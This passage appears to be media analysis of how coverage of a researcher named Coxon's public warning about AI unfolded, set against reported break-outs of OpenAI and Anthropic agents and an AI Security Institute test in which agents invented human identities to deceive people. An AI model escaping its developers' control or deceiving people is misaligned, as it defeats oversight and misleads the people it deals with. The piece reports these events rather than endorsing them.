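Much of the uproar had causes other than journalists' choice of Coxon as a source. OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents had broken out, and the companies announced this about a week apart that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that agents had invented human identities to deceive people during a test. Senator Richard Blumenthal was already demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. Members of Congress would probably have discussed AI that month even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

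An earlier resignation supports this. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a warning that the "world is in peril". His job was far more relevant to AI safety than Coxon's, so if a source's standing decided how much attention a warning got, his should have got more. It apparently didn't. His warning was vaguer, but it also came before the summer's break-outs.

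The companies' conduct mattered too. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for months before it became public, so the news came out only days before Coxon's post. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, which gave business reporters a reason to follow any dispute about safety. Anthropic also let Hubinger speak, while many researchers couldn't have posted what he did without risking their jobs. Future researchers may find it harder to speak. ContentGrip advises companies to list the employees who would publicly agree with a critic and talk to them before a crisis. It says the aim isn't to muzzle anyone, but an employee who gets such a call may take it as a warning to keep quiet.

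Coxon became prominent without reporters' help, drawing tens of millions of views overnight, before most newsrooms had chosen whom to call. Reporters did control how they sourced their own stories, and those choices visibly changed the coverage. The AP began with Coxon, so its story was about his fear and the companies he accused, and readers had to decide whether to trust him. On the same day, Moody began by objecting to the word "rogue", because it makes software sound like a person, and then described the break-outs themselves, so readers could start with what the agents had done.
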